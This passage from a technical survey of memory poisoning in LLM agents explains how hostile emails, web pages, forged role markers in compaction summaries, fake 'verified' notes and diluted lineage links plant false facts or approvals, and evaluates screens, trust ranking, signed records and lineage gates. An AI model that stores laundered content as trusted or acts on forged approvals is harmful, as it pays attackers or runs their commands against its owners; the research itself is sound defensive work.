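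Either the model itself or a check outside it can stop the attack at the stage of use. The model is best at rejecting implausible claims. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tested false policies at a fictional company on an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent resisted without any defence in three of 15 scenarios, including one where the planted claim about approved vendors was implausible. A changed bank account is plausible, so the purchasing assistant would have to rely on its action gate or on asking the manager.

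### What the earlier attacks assumed

Two older attacks helped shape this field, and both assumed an adversary with more access than an email provides. AgentPoison (2024) inserted examples directly into an agent's memory and tuned a trigger phrase so that requests containing the phrase would retrieve the planted examples. According to Sharma, one poisoned entry among 23,000 produced a 62% success rate. Writing directly to the store is part of C6.

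MINJA (2025) removed the need for direct access. The attacker is an ordinary user who shares a memory with the victim, a form of C4, and sends queries that lead the agent to write misleading reasoning into that memory. Sharma reports that about 98% of MINJA's injections succeeded.

Torres and colleagues object that AgentPoison and MINJA need access to the memory or the agent, which in a personal assistant would mean having the user's credentials. In their later attack, GhostWriter, the attacker only sends messages such as emails. Across five agent designs and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the hostile content, and about 60% of the attacks later took effect, so the attack remained practical without direct access.

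*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* found that genuine memories already in the store weaken the attack, which agrees with the MemoryDojo result. Sharma ran a MINJA-style attack on an agent whose store held 20 legitimate records. The false record was among the candidates for retrieval in every trial, and without a defence the agent gave the attacker's answer in 65.3% of trials. However, the store was small, and a company's real store would have more records competing with the false one.

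### When the source is one the system trusts

The email attacks described so far come from sources that the system has no particular reason to believe. With C2, the false account number arrives under the supplier's own name. It can come from a hijacked mailbox, a dishonest employee, or a web domain that the supplier let lapse and someone else registered. At the writing stage, an instruction to ignore outside content no longer helps, because the assistant has to accept bank details from its suppliers to work. At retrieval, a system that prefers trusted sources ranks the false record higher. At the point of use, the false number passes a gate that checks whether it came from the supplier.

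None of the tests above gives the attacker control of a trusted source, so they do not measure how much C2 adds. The insiders in Torres and colleagues' threat model come closest, but they only send messages and do not take over anyone's account. If the store holds the old account number, the assistant can still notice that the new one conflicts with it and ask the manager before paying. This check does not help with a new supplier, whose first bank details may already be false.

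TrapDoor, malware that steals cryptocurrency, is a real case that may involve C2. A May 2026 report by the security company Socket found it in 34 packages, in hundreds of versions, across npm, PyPI and Crates.io, registries from which programmers and coding agents install code. Any package that people already used and the attackers took over would be a case of C2, while a package the attackers published themselves would be closer to C1. Yang and colleagues cite the report to support their warning that memory can turn a brief exposure into lasting behaviour, but they do not describe any agent that stored something false from these packages.

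### What has happened in real products

Products on the market are open to the attack. Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 attacks on each of three public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the figures show that the results carry over to live products but do not estimate how often a new attack would work. With MemoryTrap, the now-fixed flaw in Claude Code that Cisco's researchers reported, one poisoned item could also spread to other users. Dash and colleagues also point to cases in Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, citing the researcher Rehberger and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42.

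A researcher's disclosure shows that a product was vulnerable, not that a criminal exploited it. The clearest evidence of deliberate use outside research is commercial. Microsoft warned that 31 companies had hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to plant recommendations for themselves, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to get stored, while instructions to send data out tended to be harder. Microsoft counted attempts, not how many assistants stored a recommendation or how many users bought something because of it. The evidence here for theft through a poisoned memory consists of demonstrations.

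### Screening a record by its content

A content screen checks a proposed record and decides whether the system may store it. The simplest kind looks for fixed patterns, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. A trained classifier scores how closely the text resembles known attacks. A model judge is a general language model that reads the text and returns a verdict, often with a confidence score. The operator sets a threshold above which the system refuses the record. The screen's *recall* is the share of attacks it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless texts it flags. Lowering the threshold usually raises both.

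Dash and colleagues ran four existing screens for prompt injection on their memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a language model with 70 billion parameters as its judge. It caught 67.67% of the attacks and flagged 1.00% of harmless texts. DataFilter caught 23.00% and flagged 53.33%, so it was more likely to flag a harmless text than an attack. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of attacks that contained a recognisable sign, such as a command or heavy repetition, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary facts, experiences or tasks. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks did not help, and retraining two of the other screens raised the share of attacks they caught by less than ten percentage points.

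Some attacks leave a trace inside the model. Pulipaka and colleagues trained small classifiers on the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a document. The best classifier scored between 0.93 and 0.99 at separating poisoned from clean documents, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the poisoned documents contained text written to make the assistant save a memory, which a false invoice doesn't need because saving account numbers is already part of the assistant's job.

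Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested screening on false statements that contain no instructions, using Aegis, a memory layer that Karunanidhi's own company develops. Aegis screens each record in four stages: it checks the format, looks for secrets such as passwords, applies fixed rules against injection, and in some cases uses a language model to classify the record. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as that model, the screen caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a test set and flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks. (The abstract reports 1.5% alongside the 83.2%, but that lower figure is for the first three stages alone.) Two existing classifiers flagged 42.8% of the same harmless sentences, so Aegis was a reasonable screen to test.

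The false statements were added to LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that asserted it. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and a planted exchange put the number at 15. Nobody tuned the wording against the system, but the exchanges reused the question's key words. The 360 false records made up 1.2% of the store.

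The screen rejected none of the false records, and a false record ranked first for every question. With Claude Sonnet 5 reading the retrieved records, the system's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. Only part of the loss came from the model adopting the wrong answer, because false records can also crowd out the evidence and leave the model unable to answer. An attack success rate would miss those cases, so Karunanidhi measures how much of the memory's usefulness remains.

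A sentence that states the wrong number of playlists reads just like one that states the right number. Fei and colleagues prove that the same difficulty exists for fake invoices. Karunanidhi tested one product against an attacker who did not adapt, and an adaptive attacker would probably have done more damage.

### Ranking by provenance

If a screen cannot tell which record is false, the system can at least prefer records from better sources when it searches. Aegis does this by adding a trust term to the score of each record m for a query q:

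score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m) + other terms

Here sim(q, m) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings (numerical representations) of the query and the record. It approaches 1 when the two are close in meaning. The trust value τ(m) depends only on the channel. It is 0 for untrusted content and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. The weights w_s and w_t set how much each term counts.

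Suppose a false record from an untrusted channel matches the query better than the genuine one, by an amount Δ, and the other terms are equal. The genuine record stays ahead only if its advantage in trust outweighs that amount:

Δ < 0.7 · w_t / w_s

Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, which puts the limit at 0.175. The false records had an advantage of 0.32 because they reused the wording of the questions. The trust term therefore made no measurable difference to accuracy, which was 31.7% with it and 30.0% without it.

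Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which moved the limit to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, but only the false records in this test were labeled untrusted, so the label identified them. In a second store, where about 19% of the content was harmless but untrusted, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 70.0%, partly because none of the harmless untrusted records held an answer and removing them reduced distraction.

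A third store contained no false records, but the evidence for each answer had arrived through an untrusted channel. Without the trust term, the system answered 85.8% of the questions correctly. With the heavier weighting, it answered only 4.2% correctly, because the ranking excluded every record that held an answer. The system declined to answer in 96.2% of cases, which is safer than giving a wrong answer but leaves the memory useless. A purchasing assistant that uses these weights and labels all outside email as untrusted might never retrieve the bank details that suppliers send by email.

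Even with the heavier weighting, false records made up 8.8% of what the system retrieved from the first store, down from 20%. Their wording matched the questions closely enough to offset part of the penalty, an advantage that ordinary untrusted records lacked. Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works for this formula at the similarities in these stores, and proposes limiting how many of the retrieved records may be untrusted. Nobody has tested that proposal on Aegis. It would still let the system retrieve genuine untrusted evidence, but a false record could take one of the permitted places.

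### Why no content filter can promise the worst case

Sharma states the limit of content filters as a theorem. Let f be a filter that receives a stored record m and a query q, and returns 1 if the record may enter the model's context and 0 if it may not. The filter is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same decision, and it considers only content. Sharma claims that for any such filter and any target query q*, an attacker with unlimited resources who adapts to the filter can find a false record m* for which

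f(m*, q*) = 1

If the model then repeats what the record claims, the filter cannot guarantee any limit below 100% on the attacker's chance of success.

The theorem assumes that, for any query and any required level of similarity, some fluent text has an embedding at least that similar to the query's. The attacker starts with such a text and adds a false claim. In a long text, one added claim changes the embedding only slightly, so the record still counts as relevant and reads as normal prose. The assumption is easy to believe at moderate levels of similarity, since Karunanidhi's false records scored higher on similarity than the genuine ones without any search. It is more doubtful at similarities close to 1, because only a near copy of the query would qualify, but ordinary retrieval does not require so close a match.

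The theorem is stated for every deterministic content filter, but its proof shows only that the record passes filters that set a threshold on properties such as relevance. A filter that rejects everything is a counterexample, because it is deterministic, considers only content and admits no false record. So is a filter that admits only sentences from a verified list. Neither would suit an assistant that has to learn new facts, so the theorem needs the further condition that the filter must admit new and plausible statements.

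Under that condition, the result follows from Alpay and Alpay's two-worlds argument without embeddings. A filter that admits an invoice with the supplier's true account number would also admit the identical invoice if the supplier banked elsewhere and the number were false.

Sharma also tested a filter that combined banned keywords, a rough measure of randomness in the text and a check for unusual content. Attacks written as ordinary company policy succeeded in 86.7% to 100% of scenarios with the filter, compared with 93.3% to 100% without any defence. The filter was simple and each rate came from only 15 scenarios, so the test is more an illustration of the theorem than evidence for it.

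The theorem shows that a successful record exists, not that attackers will usually find one, so a filter can still be useful on average. Suppose the purchasing assistant receives 10,000 proposed records, of which 10 are attacks, and a screen performs as PromptArmor did on MPBench. It would stop about seven attacks, miss three and wrongly refuse about 100 genuine records. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a refusal does and whether a person can review it. An operator can also run simple screening on every write, since the fixed stages of Aegis take tens of microseconds per record, and keep the slower model judge for untrusted channels.

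But a benchmark average holds only for that benchmark's mix of attacks, and real attackers choose their own mix. If all 10 attacks looked like ordinary facts or experiences, the same screen would stop about four, and it might stop none if they were bare false statements like Karunanidhi's. Attackers can also tune their text to get past defences or make it more robust in general. The optimised attack by Zang and colleagues still changed the agent's behaviour in 41% to 66% of cases under eight defences.

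The theorem does not apply to checks that use something beyond the text, such as a bank's confirmation of who holds the account. It also does not cover methods that rely on signatures or random sampling, such as the signed memory Sharma proposes.

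## How provenance is erased or forged

Checking only a record's text cannot distinguish a false account number from a true one, so the owner of a purchasing assistant has to rely partly on where the number came from. An adversary can defeat that check in four ways. The assistant may drop the origin label from a stranger's email when it rewrites the email as its own note. It may accept a label that names the supplier when the supplier sent nothing. The label may be correct, but an intruder in the supplier's mailbox may have sent the number. Or the payment rule may list the manager's approval among its original sources but omit the stranger's email that supplied the number.

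### Rewriting a stranger's words as the system's own

Laundering, the first of these, is the easiest for the adversary, who needs only C1 and forges nothing because the system itself removes the label. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* describes the steps. In one task, the agent reads a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow whenever someone sets up monitoring. When the agent condenses the page into a stored note, it describes the workflow as the user's own. In a later task, it retrieves the note and acts on what looks like the user's habit.

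The paper measures how often notes laundered outside content, by presenting it as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation, and how often the agent then took an unauthorised action. The two rates can differ widely. On scenarios derived from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, Qwen2.5-3B laundered 99.0% of the hostile content, but only 8.3% of the attacks led to an action. The mislabelled notes are still a risk because they stay in the store for other tasks. In a test using a local web server that recorded real changes, Mistral-7B wrote the notes and laundered 95.0% of the content, and 90.0% of 20 attacks succeeded.

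Most of the models that wrote these notes were small, and they were asked to write helpful memories but not asked to track sources. The rates therefore reflect a summariser without safeguards more than a current product. But asking the model to mention sources in the wording of its notes did not help. On synthetic cases with Qwen2.5-3B, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time with such notes and 86.7% without them, because nothing checked the wording before the agent acted.

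*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces a similar path through the source code of OpenClaw. An outsider emails a tip about a daily health check, including a web address he controls. The agent summarises the email in a note that contains the address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the outsider's address. OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but that doesn't block this job because the owner requested it. The owner sees that the agent is scheduling something but has no easy way to see who supplied the address. The paper presents a design and gives no success rates, so it is unknown how often a model would complete these steps.

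When outside content arrives, OpenClaw wraps it in markers and adds a security warning, according to Maloyan and Namiot. Only the model reads these labels, so they have no effect on later parts of the program once the model has written its note.

### When a trusted tool repeats hostile input

Passing a claim through a tool can hide its source even if the tool doesn't paraphrase it. For example, an audited program may accurately extract a false account number from an invoice emailed by an outsider. If the assistant labels the result with only the tool's name, the record carries the tool's trust level and omits the email.

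*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* includes a rule that a tool's output inherits the low trust of its input. This rule would prevent attacks through a trusted tool, but the paper does not measure such attacks.

Ouyang and Hou scripted a test in which hostile text reached the store by a route the agent treated as legitimate, such as a tool's output, a message from another agent or an authenticated upload. The agent signed the resulting record with its own key. A defence that checked only signatures blocked records from unknown writers but let this attack through. Because the script fixed the agent's behaviour, the test shows that such a record passes the check because its signature is valid, but not how often a real agent would sign one.

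### When a coding agent compresses its history

When a coding agent's conversation no longer fits in the context window, the harness (the program around the model) has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined this step, called compaction, in nine open-source harnesses.

Each harness stores messages with a type that shows whether the user, the model or a tool produced them. Five of the harnesses (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) then flatten the conversation into a single string, in which a text marker before each message identifies its author. They do not neutralise the same marker when it appears inside a file or a web page. An attacker can therefore add a line to a setup guide that starts with the user's marker and says the user has already approved running a certain script. After flattening,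 that line looks exactly like one the user typed, so an accurate summariser lists the approval among the user's instructions. The summary has no field for origin, and the harness has discarded the only copy that showed that the line came from a web server.

The other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) pass the messages to the summariser with their types intact, so the attacker's line remains part of a tool's output. Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in all nine harnesses and ran 15 trials on each, using the harness's own summarising prompt and three models. A model judge decided whether the summary attributed the approval to the user.

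| Harness | How it passes messages to the summariser | False approval attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Flattened text | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | Flattened text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Flattened text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Typed messages | 0 of 15 each |

In a larger test with 72 trials for each of three developers' models, pi laundered only 67% to 69%. Part of the difference may come from the mix of texts. When Dabirsiaghi compared the same words with and without the forged marker, pi attributed them to the user in 87% of trials with the marker and 6% without it. Most of the misattribution here therefore came from the forged marker, a false label that the harness accepts, and much less came from discarding the origin alone.

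That 6% is far below the 99.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, which needed no forged marker, but the two studies differ in several ways. The compaction test used much stronger models and counted only claims attributed to the user, whereas the earlier test also counted content presented as an established workflow. The two tests also planted different kinds of claims. A summariser can easily mistake a recommended workflow for the user's practice, but it has less reason to credit the user with an approval that a web page mentions. An adversary who cannot forge the marker would probably do better with a plausible habit or fact, such as an account number, than with a claimed permission.

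Dash and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to an inherent limit of language models. In the flattening harnesses, however, ordinary code causes it by destroying the distinction before the summariser receives the text. The similar rates across the three developers' models support this reading.

Summarising again does not remove the false approval. At each of five successive compactions, pi's summaries attributed it to the user in 67% of 18 chains. The approval also reached the summary under the user's name regardless of length, in all three trials at each of seven sizes up to about 908,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads).

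### From a laundered approval to an executed command

Dabirsiaghi also gave the summaries to a fresh agent that could run commands without any permission check. With the forged approval, the agent ran the attacker's command in five of five trials when the history was about 26,000 tokens long, and in two of five when it was about 263,000. The counts were the same when the user had genuinely approved the command, and the agent never ran it without an approval. The agent was more cautious after a long session, but equally so for forged and genuine approvals.

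Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the poisoned conversation in 10 of 18 attempts, so the execution tests used only OpenAI's models.

The most realistic test ran the actual pi program with GPT-5.6 Luna and a scripted user. Before compaction, the agent read the setup script, noticed that it downloaded software over an unprotected connection, and declined to run it. In one recorded session, the summary then kept those concerns but added that the user had approved the script. The user asked what came next, and the agent ran it two seconds later. Overall, the agent refused before compaction and ran the script afterwards in three of six sessions with the forged line, and in none of five sessions without it. (A sixth clean session is not in that count because the agent ran the script before any compaction.)

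These are small numbers from a deliberately short session in which the scripted user triggered compaction by hand. The payload was harmless, and a version that would have stolen credentials never ran, even when the agent believed that the user had approved it. But a laundered instruction does not have to look alarming to be useful to an attacker. When a planted constraint put a certain folder off limits, the agent's plans avoided that folder in 92% of 48 trials, compared with 98% with a genuine constraint and 6% with none. An attacker who had hidden a flaw in that folder could use such a constraint to keep the folder out of a code review.

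The attacker in these tests had only C1 but got the effect of C3, because the harness stored its labels in text the attacker could write.

### Stolen keys, misissued keys and reused approvals

When the system checks digital signatures, an adversary can no longer impersonate the user with just a line of text. But an adversary who steals the supplier's key can sign a message that contains a false account number, and the assistant will verify it as the supplier's. The adversary can also date the message before the theft. The signature would still verify, and only a separate log of when each record arrived could expose the false date.

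In Ouyang and Hou's design, one host program holds the writers' signing keys, so an intruder who broke into it might obtain several keys at once.

An attacker doesn't need to steal a supplier's signing key if he can corrupt the list that records who owns each key. Once his own key is listed under the supplier's name, the verifier accepts his signature as the supplier's. In an early version of the MemLineage software, registering an identity a second time silently replaced the old key. Ouyang and Hou changed this after recognising that a partly trusted host could attach an attacker's key to an existing identity.

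The web's certificate system has failed in this way. Browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to sign statements about which key belongs to which website. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google's domains, among others. The certificates came from DigiNotar's own system and had valid signatures, so browsers accepted the key holder as Google. Attackers used this to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

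Even a system with sound keys may rely on unsigned labels for confirmations. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* tested a defence that depends on such labels. It blocked every attack while the labels were correct. When the labels were false, it still followed its rules but let some attacks through. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmation labels, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they marked 10% of actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% succeeded.

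An adversary can also reuse a genuine approval without intercepting or resending any message. For example, an email claiming that an approved payment failed might make the assistant pay again, unless the system treats each approval as good for only one use, as Maloyan and Namiot propose.

Attackers can also exploit approvals that are too broad. OpenClaw asks the owner to approve certain commands, but the approval applies to the tool regardless of where its data came from. In the purchasing example, an approval to use the payment service would cover a payment to any account, including one given in a stranger's email.

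### A correct label on a false statement

An adversary with C2 does not have to tamper with provenance. The false account number comes from the supplier's own mailbox, so the record's label is correct, and the payment rule the assistant later derives from the record inherits the same trust.

A break-in at a supplier's mailbox can look like the case where a tool repeats a hostile invoice, but the system can avoid the tool failure by keeping the link between the tool's output and the email behind it. A more detailed history would not reveal that the supplier's mailbox was compromised, because the history ends at that mailbox. Good provenance can still show which records depend on the supplier once someone discovers the break-in.

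### Forging the agent's memory of its own work

An agent may also trust a note because it believes it wrote the note itself. If its memory shows that it has already checked something, it can reasonably skip checking it again. FARMA, an attack by Karamchandani and colleagues, exploits this by planting notes that imitate the agent's records of past decisions.

The attacker needs permission to write to the agent's memory, which he might get through a compromised plugin, a memory shared with other users or an insider's account. He cannot change the model or its instructions, or watch the agent work. He knows how the agent formats its notes, because the format is public for many agent systems. He sets two fields in each note, one naming the agent as the source and one marking the note as verified. He needs capability C4 to write and C3 to claim the agent's name, but C3 takes no extra effort when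 the store accepts whatever label the writer supplies.

The attacker first plants three notes, each claiming that earlier checks covered a certain kind of data. None of them tells the agent to skip anything, so a filter that looks for such commands finds none. The attacker then adds more notes in ten rounds, citing more earlier runs each time. These notes make the false history more likely to turn up in a search and make it look like established practice. The manufactured agreement also defeats defences that look for outliers. In the purchasing example, the notes might claim that the assistant had already confirmed the supplier's new account number with the bank and had paid that account many times.

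Karamchandani and colleagues ran each task once with an empty memory and once with the planted notes, for 50 trials in each setting. They counted an attack only if the agent acted carefully when its memory was empty and did what the attacker wanted when its memory held the planted notes.

| Simulated agent | What the attacker wanted | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Import patient data without validating it | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% with each |
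| Question answering | Answer without looking anything up | GPT-4o-mini | 52% |
| Online shopping | Buy without comparing products | GPT-4o-mini | 48% |

The differences probably depend on what else the agent could see. The health records agent had to choose between two ways of importing the data, and it saw nothing that contradicted the planted notes. The question-answering agent saw two retrieved passages, and the shopping agent saw three product listings. A decision to pay an invoice resembles the health records case, unless the assistant also retrieves an older account number. These were simulations with models from 2024, so the 100% figure is not an estimate for current products.

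By contrast, the agent rarely acted on forgeries in a compaction experiment by Dabirsiaghi. The conversation contained a genuine record of the agent inspecting a script and refusing to run it. The attacker's document added forged text in the user's voice, the agent's voice or both, and in one version a forged tool result as well. The agent ran the command in one of 40 trials with a forgery. The summaries often still accepted the user's supposed approval, but one of the two models openly rejected the claim that the agent had verified the script, because the rest of the conversation contradicted it.

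The two results are compatible because a summariser can compare a claim about the agent's own work with the actions in the same conversation, whereas an agent that retrieves an isolated note weeks later has nothing to compare it with. The loss of the original history therefore helps FARMA. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), which proposes recording what the agent actually did, points out that signatures do not stop FARMA because its notes arrive through an authorised channel. A signature would help only if it identified the plugin as the writer, instead of certifying everything in the store as the agent's own.

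### A hostile record that the agent composes itself

Ouyang and Hou describe an attack, sleeper-via-derivation, in which the agent itself writes the hostile record, using material that the adversary has left in an untrusted source. This differs from FARMA, where the agent never wrote the false notes.

The adversary first publishes ordinary prose with no command or trigger phrase in it. Its names, framing or style make a certain later conclusion more likely. The agent reads the text during routine work, summarises it and stores the summary under its own name. In later requests, the agent retrieves that summary and writes new ones from it, so the content may pass through several generations of notes. Finally, while handling an apparently unrelated request, the agent retrieves the latest note and calls a sensitive tool because of it. The adversary needs only C1 and does nothing after publishing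 the text. A check on the last note would correctly find that the agent wrote and signed it.

In the scripted test, this attack always succeeded against an agent with no defence and against one that checked only signatures, because the script determined the outcome. Ouyang and Hou also tried a simpler, live version in which the agent summarised a vendor's document in one session and worked from the summary alone in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the sensitive call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10, while GPT-5.2 never did. With so few trials the true rates could be quite different, but the attack clearly works only if the model does what the attacker needs at each step.

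Neither test shows how well an adversary could split an attack across several harmless-looking documents. Dabirsiaghi also leaves split attacks out of the compaction tests, and points to work by Liu, Zhang and She on summarisers that join innocent fragments into a malicious instruction.

### Leaving out the true ancestry

A system can catch the composed record if it tracks the record's descent from an untrusted page, so the adversary's remaining option is to erase that link. He can attempt this in the MemLineage design because it estimates how strongly each possible parent influenced the new record and ignores weak links.

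Let t(p) be the risk level of a parent record p, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external content. Let w(p, c) be its estimated influence on the new record c, from 0 to 1, and let τ be the threshold below which a link does not count. The new record gets the risk level

t(c) = max over parents p of { t(p) if w(p, c) > τ, otherwise 0 }

A record is as risky as its riskiest strong parent. If no parent is strong enough, the record's risk is 0 and it counts as trusted.

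Suppose the purchasing assistant derives its payment rule from a stranger's email, at level 3, and the manager's approval, at level 0. With τ = 0.3, if the email's influence is estimated at 0.5, the rule gets level 3 and the gate refuses payments based on it. If the estimate is 0.2, the rule gets level 0, even though the account number still comes from the stranger.

Ouyang and Hou demonstrate three ways to lose the link, each with a single scripted check:

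- *Parent omission.* The agent writes the record without declaring the untrusted parent, and no recent search of the store reveals it. The system sees a record with no parents and trusts it.
- *Edge dilution.* The system lists the untrusted parent, but trusted records appear to account for most of the content. With the influence of the outside text at 0.2 and τ at 0.3, the sensitive action went ahead, and at 0.5 the gate stopped it.
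- *Semantic laundering.* The content passes through several paraphrases, and the estimated influence drops each time. Starting at 0.9 and keeping 70% of its value at each further step, it reaches 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22 at the fifth link. That is below 0.3, so the system drops the link and trusts the fifth note.

The last example assumes this rate of decline and does not measure it in a real model, but it shows why a threshold that works for one summary may fail for a summary of summaries. Counting everything in the model's context as a full parent would prevent dilution, but it would also mark many harmless records as risky and still miss any parent the system never recorded.

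Suppressed ancestry is harder to notice than a missing label because the stored history looks complete. An inspector who traced the payment rule back would find a genuine approval from the manager and might stop there.

### What each failure leaves in the store

| Failure | Capability needed | What an inspector of the store would see |
|---|---|---|
| The system paraphrases outside text and drops its label | C1 | A note in the system's own words, with no link to the email or page |
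| A trusted tool repeats hostile input | C1 | A record correctly attributed to the tool, with no mention of what the tool read |
| The system accepts a forged role marker | C1, if the program keeps its labels in text the adversary can write | An approval attributed to the user, with no matching message if the original conversation survives |
| The adversary signs with a stolen or misissued key | C3 | A valid signature under the name of someone who did not write the record |
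| The adversary reuses a genuine approval | C1 if he can prompt the agent to repeat the action; otherwise access to stored or delivered messages | One authentic approval, and several actions if the system logs them |
| A trusted source lies | C2 | A correct label on a false claim |
| The adversary forges the agent's past reasoning | C4, plus C3 if the store checks who wrote a note | Notes in the agent's usual format, describing work that no log of its actions confirms |
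| The true ancestry is missing | C1, if the system fails to record or count the link | A plausible history that omits the untrusted root |

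## Tying what a record may do to where it came from

Knowing where an account number came from protects the company only if something checks that origin before the assistant pays. Designs for this check differ in what they base the decision on. Some use a signature, which shows who wrote a record, or a lineage graph, which shows which earlier records it came from. Others label untrusted material and everything derived from it, or limit how far one channel can shift the system's beliefs. For claims about the assistant's own past work, a log can show whether the work took place.

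### Signed records

SMSR, the defence that Sharma proposes, attaches a tag to each record when the assistant writes it:

tag = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ‖ time)

The bars join the three fields into one string. HMAC is a keyed checksum. Only a program that holds the secret key K can compute the tag, and changing one character of the content changes the tag. When the assistant searches its store, SMSR discards every record whose tag does not match. The company therefore has to trust the service that holds the key and every program that can get a tag from it.

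In Sharma's company-policy scenarios, the tags stopped every false record that an intruder inserted directly into the database. But a legitimate user can plant a false record by talking to the assistant, which then tags it like any other. With tags as the only defence, these attacks succeeded 93.3% to 100% of the time, which is no better than having no defence.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* measured the same failure with FARMA, an attack in which an authorised writer plants notes about safety checks that never took place. With SMSR-style signatures, 99% to 100% of attacks made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini skip the real check, about the same as with no defence. Reworded notes worked on Llama-3.1-8B only 44% of the time, with or without signatures.

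SMSR has a second component for lying users, which that test left out. It retrieves m candidate records, draws k of them at random, asks the model the question, and repeats this n times. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and SMSR returns an answer with the most common label. Suppose t of the m candidates are false. The probability that one draw contains no false record is

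p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Sharma's certificate, a proven upper limit on attack success, is the probability that at least half of the draws contain a false record:

δ = Σ C(n, i) · (1 − p)ⁱ · pⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = ⌈n/2⌉ to n

The limit assumes the worst case, in which every draw that includes a false record produces the false answer. With 20 candidates, one of them false, and five draws of five records each, p is 0.75 and δ is 10.4%. In 450 trials, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. When the agent itself wrote the false record after an attacker's queries, the full defence cut the attack success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

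The protection weakens quickly as the number of false records grows. With 20 candidates, the limit is 40.2% for two false records and 68.4% for three. In a small store with ten genuine records and three false ones, the limit is 94.5%, and 92.7% of attacks succeeded. Sharma relies on write quotas and duplicate detection to keep the number of false records low.

The proof also assumes a majority vote, but the published algorithm takes the most common of three labels, so two malicious answers out of five can tie with two labelled "neither". If ties went to the attacker, the worst case with one false record among 20 would be about 37%.

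The vote suits general policy questions better than account numbers. If only one of the 20 candidates contains the supplier's true number, that candidate appears in a quarter of the draws, so most votes would not produce the number. Sharma measured a much smaller drop in correct answers to clean questions, from 90% to 85%, perhaps because several records were relevant to each answer. Each test scenario also specified a correct and a malicious answer, but a company's judge would have no such key and would have difficulty identifying which of two account numbers is false.

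### Lineage checks

MemLineage, by Ouyang and Hou, gives each writer a separate signing key, so a record that a plugin signed cannot pass as the user's. It keeps the signed records in a Merkle log, an append-only list summarised by a single hash, so anyone who kept an earlier hash can detect a later deletion or edit. Each record is also stored with a list of the records that influenced it and an estimate of how strongly each one did.

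Before a sensitive action, the gate checks the records that support it and blocks the action if any of them descends from external content through strong links. The payment rule in the purchasing example descends from the supplier's email, so the gate would block the payment, although the assistant could still mention the account number in an answer. The gate can also check each argument of a tool call separately. If the company's own supplier register held an account number with trusted provenance, the assistant could pay that account instead of refusing the payment.

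The design depends on estimating influence correctly. Ouyang and Hou offer three methods: giving every parent the same weight, asking a second language model, or reading the model's attention weights, which requires access to its internals. They prove that an untrusted label persists along any chain in which every link stays above the threshold. The proof therefore doesn't cover links that an attacker has diluted or kept out of the record. For chains of five derivations, they recommend a threshold of 0.10 or lower, rather than the 0.30 that a test of a single derivation would suggest. A lower threshold catches more laundering but restricts more harmless notes.

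In scripted tests, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack, while a signature check stopped one. The researchers also tested it on six banking attacks from AgentDojo. With ordinary settings, only one of the six succeeded against an undefended agent, which left little for a defence to prevent. The researchers then deliberately made the agent vulnerable to instructions in tool outputs. All six attacks succeeded both without a defence and with signature checks alone, but none succeeded with MemLineage. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show the gate working outside the scripted tests.

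### Labels that every derived record inherits

A system can avoid estimating influence by assuming that every input matters. Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, labels each piece of data and computes the label of any result from the labels of its inputs. To protect integrity, it gives the result the lowest trust level among those inputs. CaMeL and Fides, two recent systems for language-model agents, apply such labels within a single session. A persistent system has to keep the labels as long as it keeps the records.

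In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Yedidel Louck proposes a design of this kind called TMA-NM. A monitor outside the model labels each record by the channel it arrived on. Records from the user or a trusted tool may drive actions, the agent's own notes may inform answers but not drive actions, and untrusted external content may not drive any action. A note that the agent derives from untrusted content stays untrusted, however the agent words it.

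The monitor applies the same rule to tools, giving a tool's output the lowest trust level of anything the agent passed in, without trying to see what happens inside the tool. An invoice reader that receives a stranger's invoice therefore produces an untrusted account number. Output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs were trusted.

Suppose the May invoice has arrived and the assistant proposes to pay the number from the supplier's March email. The monitor treats email as untrusted. TMA-NM then decides as follows:

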